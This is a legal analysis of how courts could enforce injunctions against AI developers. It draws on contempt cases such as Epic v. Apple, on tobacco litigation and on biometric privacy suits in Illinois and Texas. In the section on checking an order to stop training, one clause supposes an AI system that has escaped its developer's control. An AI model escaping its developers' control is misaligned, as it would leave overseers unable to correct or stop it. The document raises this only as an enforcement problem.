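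*United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994) shows that a large contempt fine can be criminal even when the judge calls it civil. During a 1989 coal strike, a Virginia judge ordered the miners' union to stop unlawful activities such as blocking roads, and announced fines of $100,000 for each violent breach and $20,000 for each non-violent one. The fines passed $64 million, of which the judge directed about $52 million to the state and two counties. The Supreme Court held that the $52 million was a criminal punishment, so the union was entitled to a jury. Although the judge had announced the rates in advance, the union could not get the money back by obeying later, and the judge had been policing an entire code of conduct.

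Daily fines are safer when the order requires a particular act. In 2023 Twitter, now X, missed a deadline to give federal prosecutors records from Donald Trump's account. The judge had set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling each day after. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000, which an appeals court upheld. With that doubling, the fine for the thirteenth day alone would have been about $205 million, more than Anthropic's average daily revenue of $183 million in the third quarter of 2026. A plaintiff who objects to a chatbot feature might do better with an order to remove it by a certain date than with a general ban on harmful features.

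### How clear the order must be

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe "in reasonable detail" what the defendant must do or not do, rather than just refer to the complaint. The order binds the company, its officers and employees, and anyone who knows about the order and actively helps to break it. A cloud provider that knowingly rented chips for a forbidden training run could be in contempt, but the order would not restrict a rival developer's own work.

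In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a judge may impose civil contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. Bradley Taggart, an Oregon property developer, had gone through bankruptcy, which bars creditors from collecting old debts. His former business partners then pursued him for legal fees, believing he had rejoined their lawsuit and owed them for the later work. A creditor's sincere belief that it was obeying the order is usually no defence if that belief was unreasonable. Bad faith can also count against a defendant.

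An order forbidding a developer to release "unsafe" models would probably fail both tests, because experts disagree about which models are safe. But a precise order is easier to get around. If a judge bans one feature by name, the company can offer a similar one under another name. The Supreme Court will soon decide how far judges can go to stop such workarounds, in a case about Apple's App Store.

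### Epic v. Apple

Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020. Apple took 30% of purchases made inside iPhone apps and barred developers from directing customers to other ways of paying. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims but found that this ban violated California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). In September 2021 she ordered Apple to stop prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led customers to other payment methods.

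The order did not take effect until 17 January 2024, because Apple appealed all the way to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case. Appeals can delay compliance for much longer. Tobacco companies, for example, took more than a decade to publish corrective statements that a judge had ordered.

The Ninth Circuit's opinion of December 2025, reprinted in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026), describes what Apple did in the meantime. Its managers considered two plans. The first charged nothing on purchases made through links but restricted what the links could look like and where they could appear. The second dropped most of the restrictions and charged a 27% fee. Apple adopted the restrictions from the first plan and the 27% fee from the second.

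The fee left developers no financial reason to use the links. On a $10 purchase inside an app, Apple took $3, leaving the developer $7. If the customer followed a link instead, Apple took $2.70, and the developer also had to pay for card processing. If that cost 4%, the developer kept $6.90. It also lost any customers who gave up along the way, and Apple had studied how many would. Apple showed anyone who clicked a link a full-page warning, and its staff chose the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary".

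Epic complained in March 2024. Gonzalez Rogers held six days of hearings that May, came to suspect that Apple had made up its explanations for use in the lawsuit, and ordered it to hand over the documents behind its decision. Apple first claimed that many were confidential legal advice, then withdrew or lost most of those claims. After three more days of hearings, she found Apple in contempt on 30 April 2025. She wrote that one of its finance executives had lied under oath, and referred him and the company to prosecutors without taking a position on whether they should bring charges, according to Courthouse News. She also barred Apple from charging any fee on purchases made through links.

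The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but not the permanent ban on fees. The injunction had banned only fees high enough to prevent the use of links, so a ban on all fees that Apple could not lift by obeying looked like a punishment. The judges suggested that Gonzalez Rogers instead forbid fees until she had approved a reasonable one.

### What disobedience cost Apple

Apple disobeyed the injunction for more than 15 months after it took effect, and Epic waited over three and a half years after the original order for Apple to comply. Apple paid no fine for the contempt. A court could not easily have made Apple compensate Epic either because, as the Ninth Circuit noted, nobody can count the purchases that customers would have made through links that developers never added.

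Apple says, however, that obeying the order means giving up billions of dollars in commissions, according to The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over the App Store contempt finding*. In August 2026 Apple asked the judge to approve a 15% fee on purchases through links, with 10% and 5% rates for some developers, according to iClarified's *Apple Seeks Court Approval for 15% Commission on External App Purchases* (2026). Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reports that American developers were still paying no fee on these purchases in mid-November.

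Apple has lost more from the judge's response than it would have lost by charging a modest fee from the start, which might deter other companies. But a company that expects civil contempt only to make it obey in future has a reason to disobey for as long as it can. An AI developer earning $10 million a day from a forbidden feature would earn about $4.7 billion if it kept the feature for as long as Apple kept its fee. In *Leman v. Krentler-Arnold Hinge Last* (1932), a patent case, the Supreme Court allowed a judge to take the profits a company made by disobeying, as a remedy for civil contempt. A plaintiff against an AI developer could ask for the same, but the developer would dispute which profits came from the feature.

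### Whether a company must obey the spirit of an order

The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to review the contempt finding. Apple mainly argues that the injunction barred it from prohibiting links but did not mention fees. It told the justices that the Ninth Circuit conceded this point and had to rely on the injunction's "spirit" instead (Apple, 2026). Apple wants a rule that a company is in contempt only if the order clearly and unambiguously forbids exactly what the company did.

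The Ninth Circuit's answer draws on *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949). If a company could escape contempt because no order had specifically forbidden its scheme, the plaintiff would have to get a new injunction against that scheme, and the company could think of another. Epic told the justices that Apple's rule would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", according to Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*. The Ninth Circuit also read "prohibit" to include severely hindering something, which a 27% fee did.

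Apple has a fair point about notice. Companies need to know what they may do, and a judge who enforces an order's purpose, or "spirit," can enlarge the order after the fact. AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026) reports that the Justice Department, which supports neither side, also rejects the "spirit" standard. Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026) reports that 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft support Epic.

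Apple could win on the standard and still be in contempt, because the Ninth Circuit found that two of Apple's restrictions broke the literal terms of the injunction. Apple barred developers from using visible buttons and limited them to five approved phrases. The Supreme Court will hear the case on 11 January 2027, according to its docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), and will probably rule by June.

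The ruling will matter a lot for AI. For example, an order that bans training a model above a certain size would not literally cover a developer that trained two smaller models and combined them. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a judge could treat that as evasion. Under Apple's approach, the plaintiff would probably have to go back to court for a new order, and the developer might release the combined model before then.

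### Orders that protect people who did not sue

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy for everyone in the country, as they had done with President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. An injunction should go no further than giving "complete relief" to the plaintiffs with standing, though it may incidentally help other people. The Court gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music at night. The only way a judge can protect the person who sued is to order the neighbour to turn it down, which also benefits the rest of the street.

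*CASA* concerned the government, but the Court based its decision on the powers Congress gave federal judges in 1789, which judges also use against companies. Apple therefore argued that the injunction against it should protect only Epic. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because Epic runs its own game store and loses customers when other developers can't send people there. It also distinguished a permanent injunction after a finding of unfair competition from an early order on a constitutional question. The Supreme Court declined to consider that part of the case, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order* (2026), so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands without the Supreme Court's endorsement.

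In AI cases, the effect depends on whether a judge can protect the plaintiff without protecting everyone else. If a ChatGPT user asks a federal court for stronger safeguards against suicidal conversations, OpenAI could offer to add them to that user's account alone. The plaintiff would then have to show why that is not enough, or bring a class action, which *CASA* left available. An order to stop training a dangerous model is more like the order about the music, because the developer can't stop training it for only one person.

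*CASA* doesn't bind state courts, because it interprets a federal statute. The nonprofits suing in San Francisco can therefore ask for an order to protect the general public without having to address *CASA*.

### The attempt to link contempt to bonds

In May 2025 the House of Representatives tried to make some injunctions almost impossible to enforce. Section 70302 of its budget bill would have barred federal courts from using money appropriated by Congress to enforce a contempt citation "if no security was given when the injunction or order was issued". Federal courts depend on that money for nearly everything they do. Fawbush's *Big Beautiful Bill Contains Small Provision* reprints the clause, which covered orders issued before the bill as well as later ones.

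Supporters wanted judges to follow the bond requirement in Rule 65(c) and hoped that bonds would discourage weak suits. Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, drew attention to the clause, arguing that a court order without contempt is little more than advice. He said the clause would make many existing orders unenforceable, because judges have rarely required bonds from people who sue the government over their constitutional rights.

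The text did not mention the government, so it would have covered private companies. The ABA Journal's *Litigation finance tax, limits on contempt power dropped from Senate's version* describes the provision as protecting officials "and other litigants", and Fawbush gives copyright injunctions as an example. The provision would have had odd results in two AI cases. Amazon could not have used contempt to enforce its order against Perplexity because it posted no bond, while Anthropic could have enforced its order against the Defense Department because it had posted $100.

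A $1 bond would also have been enough, and Fawbush expected judges to start requiring nominal amounts. The clause would therefore have mainly affected orders already issued. It might even have covered the injunction against Apple, which needed no bond because it was permanent. Epic could have replied that the clause mentioned Rule 65(c) and so covered only the preliminary orders to which that rule applies, but the wording was loose enough for Apple to argue otherwise.

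The Senate replaced the House clause with one that would have required plaintiffs to post full security for early orders against the federal government. In June 2025 the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, found that the new version broke the rule against putting non-budget matters in a budget bill, according to Roll Call's *Injunction, immigration provisions caught in 'Byrd rule' review*. Keeping it would have taken 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. Her ruling is sometimes described as defeating the House clause, which the Senate had already dropped. The bill passed the Senate without either provision, as Campaign Legal Center's *Reconciliation Bill Passes the Senate Without Two Dangerous Provisions* reported, and Congress does not seem to have enacted anything similar since.

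### California's small penalties

Section 70302 would not have affected state courts, but California has long limited how its own judges can punish contempt. Under section 1218 of its Code of Civil Procedure, the penalty is a fine of up to $1,000, up to five days in jail, or both, for each act of disobedience. The fine goes to the court. The judge can also make the company pay the plaintiff's legal fees for the contempt proceeding. The plaintiff must prove contempt beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard that federal courts require only for criminal contempt.

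The UCL adds a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction issued under it, and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Only the attorney general and certain local government lawyers can sue for this penalty, which goes to the government, so the nonprofits could not seek it even if they won the injunction.

The table compares these sums with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $2,100 a second. The last row applies the fine schedule from the Twitter case.

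| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California contempt, one act | $1,000 | Half a second |
| Breaking a UCL injunction, one day | $6,000 | 3 seconds |
| Breaking a UCL injunction, 92 days | $552,000 | 4 minutes |
| Federal fine starting at $50,000 and doubling daily, 13 days | $410 million | 2 days |

The UCL figures assume one violation a day, but a judge might count more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, which the trial judge had calculated by counting each misleading communication. That penalty was for breaking the UCL itself, but a judge could count violations of an injunction the same way. If a developer kept offering a forbidden feature to a million users and the judge counted each user once, the maximum penalty would be $6 billion.

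California judges also have stronger tools than fines. They can jail a person until that person obeys a court order, if the person is able to obey it. In theory, they could do this to a chief executive who refuses to shut down a system. The UCL also lets them appoint a receiver, who takes over part of a business on the court's behalf. Judges would probably hesitate to take either step against a company as large as Google.

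This is a problem for the nonprofits, which probably lack standing in federal court. Epic could bring its UCL claim there because it was losing business, so Gonzalez Rogers could use the federal contempt power, which has no $1,000 limit.

### Checking an order to stop training

Suppose the nonprofits win anyway, and a judge bars five developers from building any system more capable than the best they had on 12 November 2026. Before holding anyone in contempt, the judge would have to define "more capable". A new model might be better at programming but worse at biology. A developer could also improve an existing model without training it, by giving it better tools or having many copies work together. Banning all training instead would stop developers from correcting dangerous behaviour in the systems they already have.

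A limit on computing power would be easier to write and to check. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models covers those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach that number in less than 12 days. A court that asked for a report every three months could therefore miss an entire training run. The limit would also not cover improvements that need less computing power, and developers find more of those every year.

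Someone independent would have to inspect the records. In Epic's separate case against Google over Android apps, the judge wants monthly reports on a three-year injunction, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*. The Microsoft antitrust settlement of 2002 set up a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code. A similar committee for AI could compare chip logs with electricity use and cloud bills, interview engineers under oath, and check whether chips are serving customers when the company says they are. It would need constant access to some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets, and developers would fight every part of that access.

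Apple's disobedience was easier to see than a banned training run would be. Every developer knew about the 27% fee on the day it began, but the judge still took more than 15 months to find Apple in contempt. A training run takes place inside a data centre, and outsiders may learn of it only when the model is released. If the judge then ordered the company not to use the model, or to delete it, the company would lose most of what it had gained by disobeying. But copies of a model are easy to hide, and deleting one would do little good if the system had already escaped its developer's control.

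Orders that protect individuals are much easier to check. If a judge ordered OpenAI to close the account of the man who used ChatGPT to harass his ex-girlfriend, the company could prove within minutes that it had done so. The man might open another account under a different name, but OpenAI would be in contempt only if it had failed to take all reasonable steps to comply. The parties would then argue about how hard it had to look for him.

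## What tobacco litigation shows

Smokers and their families began suing American cigarette companies in 1954, soon after laboratory studies linked smoking to lung cancer. Plaintiffs collected nothing for four decades, and then the industry agreed to the largest civil settlement in American history. Tobacco litigation is a good test of what lawsuits can do to a powerful industry because the companies had a harmful product, plenty of money and a reason to hide what they knew.

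### Forty years without a payment

Individual smokers brought more than 200 claims up to the early 1990s, and none made a company pay damages, according to Stanford law professor Robert Rabin (2008) in *Tobacco Control Strategies*. The companies argued that nobody had proved smoking caused the plaintiff's illness, and that smokers knew the risks and chose to take them.

Tobacco companies also made every case expensive. A smoker's lawyer might need a pathologist, an oncologist, an epidemiologist and an addiction specialist, while the company's lawyers questioned people from the smoker's past to show that the smoker habitually took risks. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in an internal memo that the company won by making the other side spend all of its money. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation*, nearly 150 suits ended in the 1950s and 1960s,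 but only 10 or 15 reached a verdict or a judge's ruling, and most of the other plaintiffs gave up.

Rose Cipollone's case came closest to succeeding. She started smoking at 16, in 1942, and sued Liggett and other cigarette makers with her husband in 1983, a year before she died of lung cancer. In 1988 a New Jersey jury found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, when federal law began to require warnings on packs. But the jury also found Cipollone more than half to blame, so under New Jersey law she could recover nothing on that claim. Her husband won $400,000 on a separate claim that Liggett had broken promises it made in its advertising, according to *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* in the *Tulane Law Review*.

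An appeals court overturned that award in 1990. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the federal warning-label law blocked some of the family's claims but not others, so they would have needed a new trial. They dropped the case in November 1992, after nine years.

Standing, arbitration clauses, injunction bonds and limits on contempt had almost nothing to do with these defeats. Smokers with cancer had an obvious injury, had signed no contract with the company, and sought money rather than an injunction. Removing all four barriers would not have helped them, so it may not be enough to make AI developers pay either.

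### Suing for millions of smokers at once

In 1994 a group of more than 50 law firms tried to solve the cost problem with *Castano v. American Tobacco*, a class action for every nicotine-dependent smoker in the country, perhaps 40 million people. They sought compensation for addiction, not for cancer, alleging that the companies had hidden that nicotine is addictive and had adjusted the amount in cigarettes to keep people smoking. A federal judge in Louisiana approved the class in 1995, but only to decide what the companies had done and whether they should pay punitive damages, leaving questions about individual smokers for later.

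In May 1996, the Fifth Circuit decertified a nationwide class action over nicotine addiction in *Castano v. American Tobacco Co*. It found that the trial judge had not worked out how to apply the differing laws of 50 states. It also called the claim an "immature tort" because no court had tried a case that treated addiction as the injury. Without earlier trials, nobody could tell whether the questions class members shared would matter more than the individual ones. The judges also worried that a class this large would force the companies to settle even if the claims were weak.

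The judges who refused to let smokers sue as a class thought they could sue individually, because each claim was worth a lot and some consumer laws make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. That was optimistic, since no cigarette company had ever paid a smoker damages. When the plaintiffs pointed this out, the judges answered that losing repeatedly does not entitle anyone to a class action.

The lawyers then filed similar class actions in nearly half the states. Only one reached trial, and it produced more than $240 million for programmes to help Louisiana smokers quit, according to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, an appendix to a Surgeon General's report.

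The Florida class action *Engle* did better in an unusual way. Florida's highest court threw out its $145 billion punitive damages award in 2006 and ended the class, but let former members rely on much of what the jury had decided. They did not have to prove again that cigarettes are addictive and cause certain diseases, or that the companies had conspired to hide the danger. About 8,000 people filed their own suits. By the end of 2013, juries had decided 105 of them and found for the smoker in 71. Three of the companies had also agreed in 2001 to create a $710 million fund for the class, as part of a deal that limited their appeal bonds. More than 42,000 people received $13,016 each from it.

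Another Florida class action, covering about 60,000 flight attendants who had breathed passengers' smoke, benefited the lawyers more than their clients. The companies settled mid-trial in 1997 by giving $300 million to a medical research foundation and $49 million to the lawyers. The attendants received no money, though they could still sue individually on easier terms. The industry won ten of the first eleven of those suits.

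| Case | What went wrong for the plaintiffs | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Most suits of the 1950s and 1960s | They gave up before a ruling | Cost |
| *Cipollone* | The jury mostly blamed the smoker, federal law blocked some claims, and the family would not face another trial | Merits, then cost |
| *Castano* | An appeals court broke up the class | Procedure |
| *Engle* | The state's highest court ended the class but kept many findings | Procedure |
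| *Price*, over "light" cigarettes | Illinois's highest court held that federal regulators had authorised the word | Merits |

### Why the states did better

In May 1994, Mississippi brought a new kind of claim, asking tobacco companies to repay what it had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The companies could no longer argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, because the state's taxpayers had made no such choice. The state could also estimate its costs for the whole population instead of proving what had made each patient ill.

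Rabin thinks the legal theory was shaky because the companies had profited unjustly at the state's expense only if they were responsible for smokers' illnesses, which smokers had never managed to establish. The economists Viscusi and Hersch (2009) also object, in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, that smokers tend to die early and collect less in pensions and nursing care, so by their estimate smoking saves money overall. Mississippi's lawyers called that argument "ghoulish".

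No court settled these questions, because no state's trial reached a verdict. The companies had good reason to avoid one, since leaked papers had shown that they knew far more about nicotine and cancer than they admitted, and Minnesota's lawyers obtained millions more pages in discovery. By the summer of 1997 forty states had sued, and the industry could not count on winning every case.

The tobacco industry settled with the four states nearest to trial, Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, for $36.8 billion in total. A plan for Congress to settle the rest failed in 1998. That November the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, under which the companies would pay about $206 billion over 25 years and continue paying after that. Alabama, which had refused to sue, and Iowa, whose case a court had dismissed, both got a share.

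The Minnesota settlement put the industry's documents online, where later plaintiffs could use them without paying for their own discovery. In one California case, the smoker's lawyer collected 790 of them. The judge let the jury see only ten, but the jury still awarded $50 million in punitive damages, more than twice what the lawyer had asked for. Courts later cut the award to $9 million, according to HHS's *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries*.

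That appendix also identifies the first private verdict that a cigarette company paid. Grady Carter, a Florida smoker with lung cancer, won $750,000 in August 1996 and received the money in 2001.

### What the settlement changed

The companies passed the cost on to smokers. Cigarette prices rose by 45 cents a pack, or 21%, in November 1998, according to Levy and Meara's *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement on Prenatal Smoking*. *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption* (Sloan and Trogdon, 2004) estimates from national survey data for 1990 to 2002 that by 2002 the settlements had cut the smoking rate by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and those over 65, and by 5% among people aged 21 to 65, mainly by raising prices. Earlier research implied that such a price rise would reduce smoking among pregnant women by 7% to 21%, but Levy and Meara found a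 much smaller drop in 10 million birth records.

These effects are useful, but they explain only a small part of the long decline in smoking. The share of adults who smoked fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 24.7% in 1997, before the settlement, and is nearly 10% today. Rabin gives most of the credit to public information about the risks, smoking bans and taxes. Many of the bans came after the settlement. Strict restaurant bans covered less than 1% of the country before 2002 and about 77% by 2014, according to the *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model*.

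Minnesota allows a rough comparison of how much the settlement and taxes raised cigarette prices. Prices there rose by 76 cents a pack in 1999, the year after the state settled. *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases* reports that state and federal taxes had added another $3.87 by 2017. The settlement therefore accounts for about a sixth of the combined $4.63 increase.

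Litigation may also have helped to raise cigarette taxes. In *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement*, Trogdon and Sloan (2006) found that litigation made state taxes about 10 cents a pack higher, in a period when the average tax rose by nearly 90%. If the average started near 31 cents, the figure Rabin gives, litigation accounts for roughly a third of that rise. Disclosures about the industry's conduct may have made higher taxes easier to pass.

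The settlement also banned marketing cigarettes through cartoon characters, billboards, branded merchandise and paid placement in films, and it closed the industry's main trade associations. Spending on newspaper, magazine and outdoor advertising fell sharply. But the companies increased spending on price discounts and promotional allowances from $3.4 billion in 1998 to $10.6 billion in 2005, adjusted for inflation, according to Viscusi and Hersch. Those discounts offset part of the price rise that was keeping people from smoking.

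States could spend the settlement money on anything. Between 2000 and 2005 they allocated 30% of it to health care, about 23% to budget shortfalls and only 3.5% to reducing tobacco use, according to GAO, the federal audit agency. Kentucky used half of its share to help tobacco farmers. Prevention spending has stayed low. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* puts it at 3.4% of states' settlement and tobacco tax revenue in fiscal year 2026.

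The settlement payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, which also gave states a reason to want the industry to survive. Many states had borrowed against future payments by selling bonds. When a $12 billion appeal bond threatened Philip Morris with bankruptcy in 2003, the value of the states' bonds dropped by 20%. New companies had to pay a similar charge on each pack even if they had never deceived anyone, which protected the old companies from cheaper rivals.

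Rabin's main criticism is that the settlement amount had little to do with the harm. The companies paid what the states could extract after four years of bargaining, so they did not learn from the settlement how much misleading a customer would cost them. The settlement worked fairly well as a tax on cigarettes, but much less well as an example of the deterrence that supporters of AI liability want.

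### An order that took 17 years to reach the shops

The Justice Department sued the tobacco industry in 1999 under the federal racketeering law, which Congress wrote mainly to fight organised crime. It alleged that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades. The government did not face the standing and bond rules that hinder private plaintiffs, and it could afford a long trial.

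In 2005 an appeals court ended the federal government's largest claim against the tobacco companies, a demand for $280 billion. It ruled that the racketeering law lets judges prevent future violations but not take past profits. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had committed fraud. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered them to publish corrective statements about the dangers of smoking.

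An appeals court upheld most of Judge Gladys Kessler's judgment against the cigarette makers, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010. A ban on "light" and similar words took effect that same month under a 2009 statute, independently of the judgment. The statute also gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Much of the statute came from the failed 1998 plan to settle the states' suits.

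The companies went back to court over the wording of the corrective statements, which first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, 11 years after Kessler ordered them. By then the share of adults who smoked had fallen from about 21% to 14%. Signs in shops did not appear until 2023, partly because the appeals court had told Kessler to consider the effect on shopkeepers, who were not parties to the case.

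Apple broke an order that was already in force, but the tobacco companies delayed the order against them mainly through lawful appeals and negotiation, so a stronger contempt power would not have made it take effect much sooner. An AI developer could delay an order in the same way, and a chatbot would be out of use long before an 11-year delay ended.

### Private lawyers or public officials?

Smokers sued tobacco companies for forty years and got nothing, while the states won promises of about $243 billion within five years of Mississippi's complaint. This history may seem to show that private suits failed until public officials stepped in.

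Private lawyers did much of the work in the states' lawsuits against the tobacco companies. The states hired them to run the cases, and the lawyers paid the expenses and bore the loss if the cases failed, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*, which favours such suits. The museum also notes that Cipollone's lawyers had already uncovered damaging company documents. Private suits worried the companies, which asked for protection from class actions and punitive damages in their negotiations with Congress. They withdrew their support for the legislation when later drafts left that protection out.

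The evidence also came from whistleblowers, who gave documents to journalists, members of Congress and regulators at the same time as the documents reached the lawyers. Even so, Rabin thinks the full story "might never have become a part of the public record" without litigation, and he singles out the discovery in Minnesota's lawsuit.

The states' suits against the tobacco companies probably succeeded because the states and private lawyers each supplied something the other lacked. Private lawyers brought money, experience and some of the documents, while the states had a claim that did not depend on whether smokers were to blame. Documents from these suits later helped individual smokers win their own cases.

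One private suit did change the industry's behaviour before the national settlement. In the early 1990s Janet Mangini, a San Francisco lawyer, sued R.J. Reynolds under California's UCL, alleging that its cartoon mascot, Joe Camel, was aimed at children. In 1997 the company settled for $10 million and agreed to end the campaign. Federal regulators were also pursuing the company over Joe Camel by then, so Mangini's suit may not have been the only reason. She could sue on behalf of the public because voters had not yet passed Proposition 64, whose requirements now apply to nonprofits that want to halt AI development.

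### How AI cases differ

The judges in *Castano* wanted individual trials to establish how a new kind of claim works before anyone tried it as a class action. Claims that a chatbot caused psychosis are at least as new as the smokers' claims were, but many chatbot users, unlike the smokers, are bound by arbitration clauses. If arbitrators decide these claims in private, courts may never build up the record of trials that would justify a class action.

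The *Engle* approach could suit AI better than a full class action. A jury could decide once whether a chatbot's design was defective and whether the company knew about the defect, and each user would then prove only their own injury. Plaintiffs would still have to overcome the class-action waiver.

AI plaintiffs have an advantage in timing. Lung cancer usually appears decades after someone starts smoking, so lawyers in tobacco cases had to reconstruct which brands a person had smoked, how much, and what they had believed at the time. A chatbot can harm someone within months, and the company may have a record of every message. But tobacco plaintiffs could rely on large studies linking smoking to cancer. Researchers know much less about how often chatbots cause psychosis or suicide, so a developer can more easily argue that the harm would have happened anyway.

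The tobacco settlement reduced harm in a way that would not carry over well to AI. Every cigarette does some damage, so a charge on each pack prevents harm by making people smoke less. A charge on each chatbot subscription would reduce chatbot use without making the chatbots safer. An AI settlement would need to require specific safety changes, or make the payments rise with the number of people injured. The 1998 plan had included similar penalties, of up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall enough, but the states gave them up in the final agreement.

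The states suing OpenAI also lack an equivalent of the Medicaid bills. Their case is mainly about the company's safety claims, so they may have to prove what it said and knew instead of presenting a total for public spending.

When Congress required warning labels on cigarettes in the 1960s, it also limited what more states could require. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that this limit barred some of the Cipollones' claims. A federal AI law that required only brief warnings could likewise bar some claims by injured users, unless Congress stated clearly that they could still sue under state law.

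## What privacy and social media litigation shows

Smokers who sued had to prove what made each of them ill. A legislature can remove that burden by letting the people affected sue for a fixed sum for each violation of a statute. Illinois did this in 2008 for biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. Texas has a similar law, in force in its present form since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. Many of the same companies collected the same data in both states, so comparing the two is close to a natural experiment on whether private suits matter.

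### Illinois and Texas

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric data, why, and for how long, and to get their written consent. A person can recover $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one, plus lawyers' fees. Texas also requires notice and consent, and its attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

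Private suits over biometric privacy in Illinois increased sharply after *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019). An amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for his season pass without his mother's written consent. She did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the print. The Illinois Supreme Court let her sue because the legislature had meant to protect people's control over their biometric data, and the boy had lost that control.

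Plaintiffs filed 57 suits under the Illinois law in 2017, according to Legal Newsline, a news site that covers civil litigation. *DMCAR Trend #4*, by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies in these cases, counts 362 in 2022, 417 in 2023, 427 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. Texas's attorney general did not bring a case under the Texas law until February 2022, when he sued Meta, Facebook's parent, over a feature that recognised faces in users' photos. He sued Google that October.

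| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone whose data a company mishandles | The attorney general |
| Highest sum per violation | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Suits filed, 2022 to 2025 | 1,356 | A handful at most |
| What Facebook (now Meta) paid | $650 million, approved in 2021 | $1.4 billion over five years, agreed in 2024 |
| The same sum per resident | About $51 | About $45 |
| Who received it | Users who filed claims | The state |

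Facebook paid roughly the same per resident in Illinois and Texas, but the Illinois payment came three years earlier. Google's payments are harder to compare. It paid $100 million in Illinois over its photo app and $1.375 billion in Texas in 2025, but the Texas sum also settled claims over location tracking and private browsing. *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026) reports that Illinois consumers have obtained over $800 million in total from Meta, Google and TikTok.

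Texas also had an easier job than the Illinois plaintiffs, who sued Facebook in 2015 and spent five years on the case. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would stop recognising faces in photos and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Texas sued three months later, so its $1.4 billion settlement cannot have caused that change. The Illinois suit may have contributed, but so may a 2019 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order that required Facebook to get clear consent for face recognition.

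The products that companies keep out of Illinois and Texas are better evidence. In 2018 Google released a feature that matched selfies with faces in famous paintings, but withheld it in both states, although Texas had not yet enforced its law. Meta also left out both states when it began testing face recognition against scam advertisements in 2024. A large penalty apparently deters some conduct even when only an official can collect it, at least if the company has careful lawyers and the feature is minor. Facebook ran its more valuable photo-tagging feature in both states for about a decade.

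The comparison is less informative about smaller companies. Many Illinois defendants are employers that scan workers' fingerprints to record their hours. An attorney general with a limited budget is unlikely to pursue a warehouse with 80 employees, and Texas's biometric law does not let those employees sue.

### When the company argues that the plaintiff was harmed

Companies often move Illinois class actions to federal court, which federal law allows for many class actions worth more than $5 million. There the plaintiff needs a concrete injury under Article III, and *Rosenbach* does not remove that requirement.

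The federal requirement of a concrete injury has led to some odd arguments. Christine Bryant had to give her fingerprint to use a vending machine at work. She sued the operator, Compass, in state court, and Compass moved the case to federal court. Bryant then argued that the federal court had to send the case back because she had suffered no concrete injury, while Compass argued that she had.

In 2020 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, let one of Bryant's claims against Compass stay in federal court but not the other. It held that taking her fingerprint without informed consent invaded her privacy. Compass had also failed to publish a policy on how long it kept the data, but it owed that duty to the public at large, so the court found no injury to Bryant in particular. The next year the same court sent a suit against Clearview AI, which sells face recognition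 to the police, back to state court. The plaintiffs had alleged only that Clearview profited from their data, and had deliberately claimed no other harm.

In these cases, a company that wins on standing only sends the suit back to a court that will hear it, and may end up worse off. Standing mattered much more for Facebook, which was defending the Illinois claims in a federal court in California. Winning on standing there might have let Facebook escape the class action, or forced it to start again in another court. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2019 that scanning someone's face without consent is a concrete injury. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in January 2020, and Facebook announced a settlement the same month.

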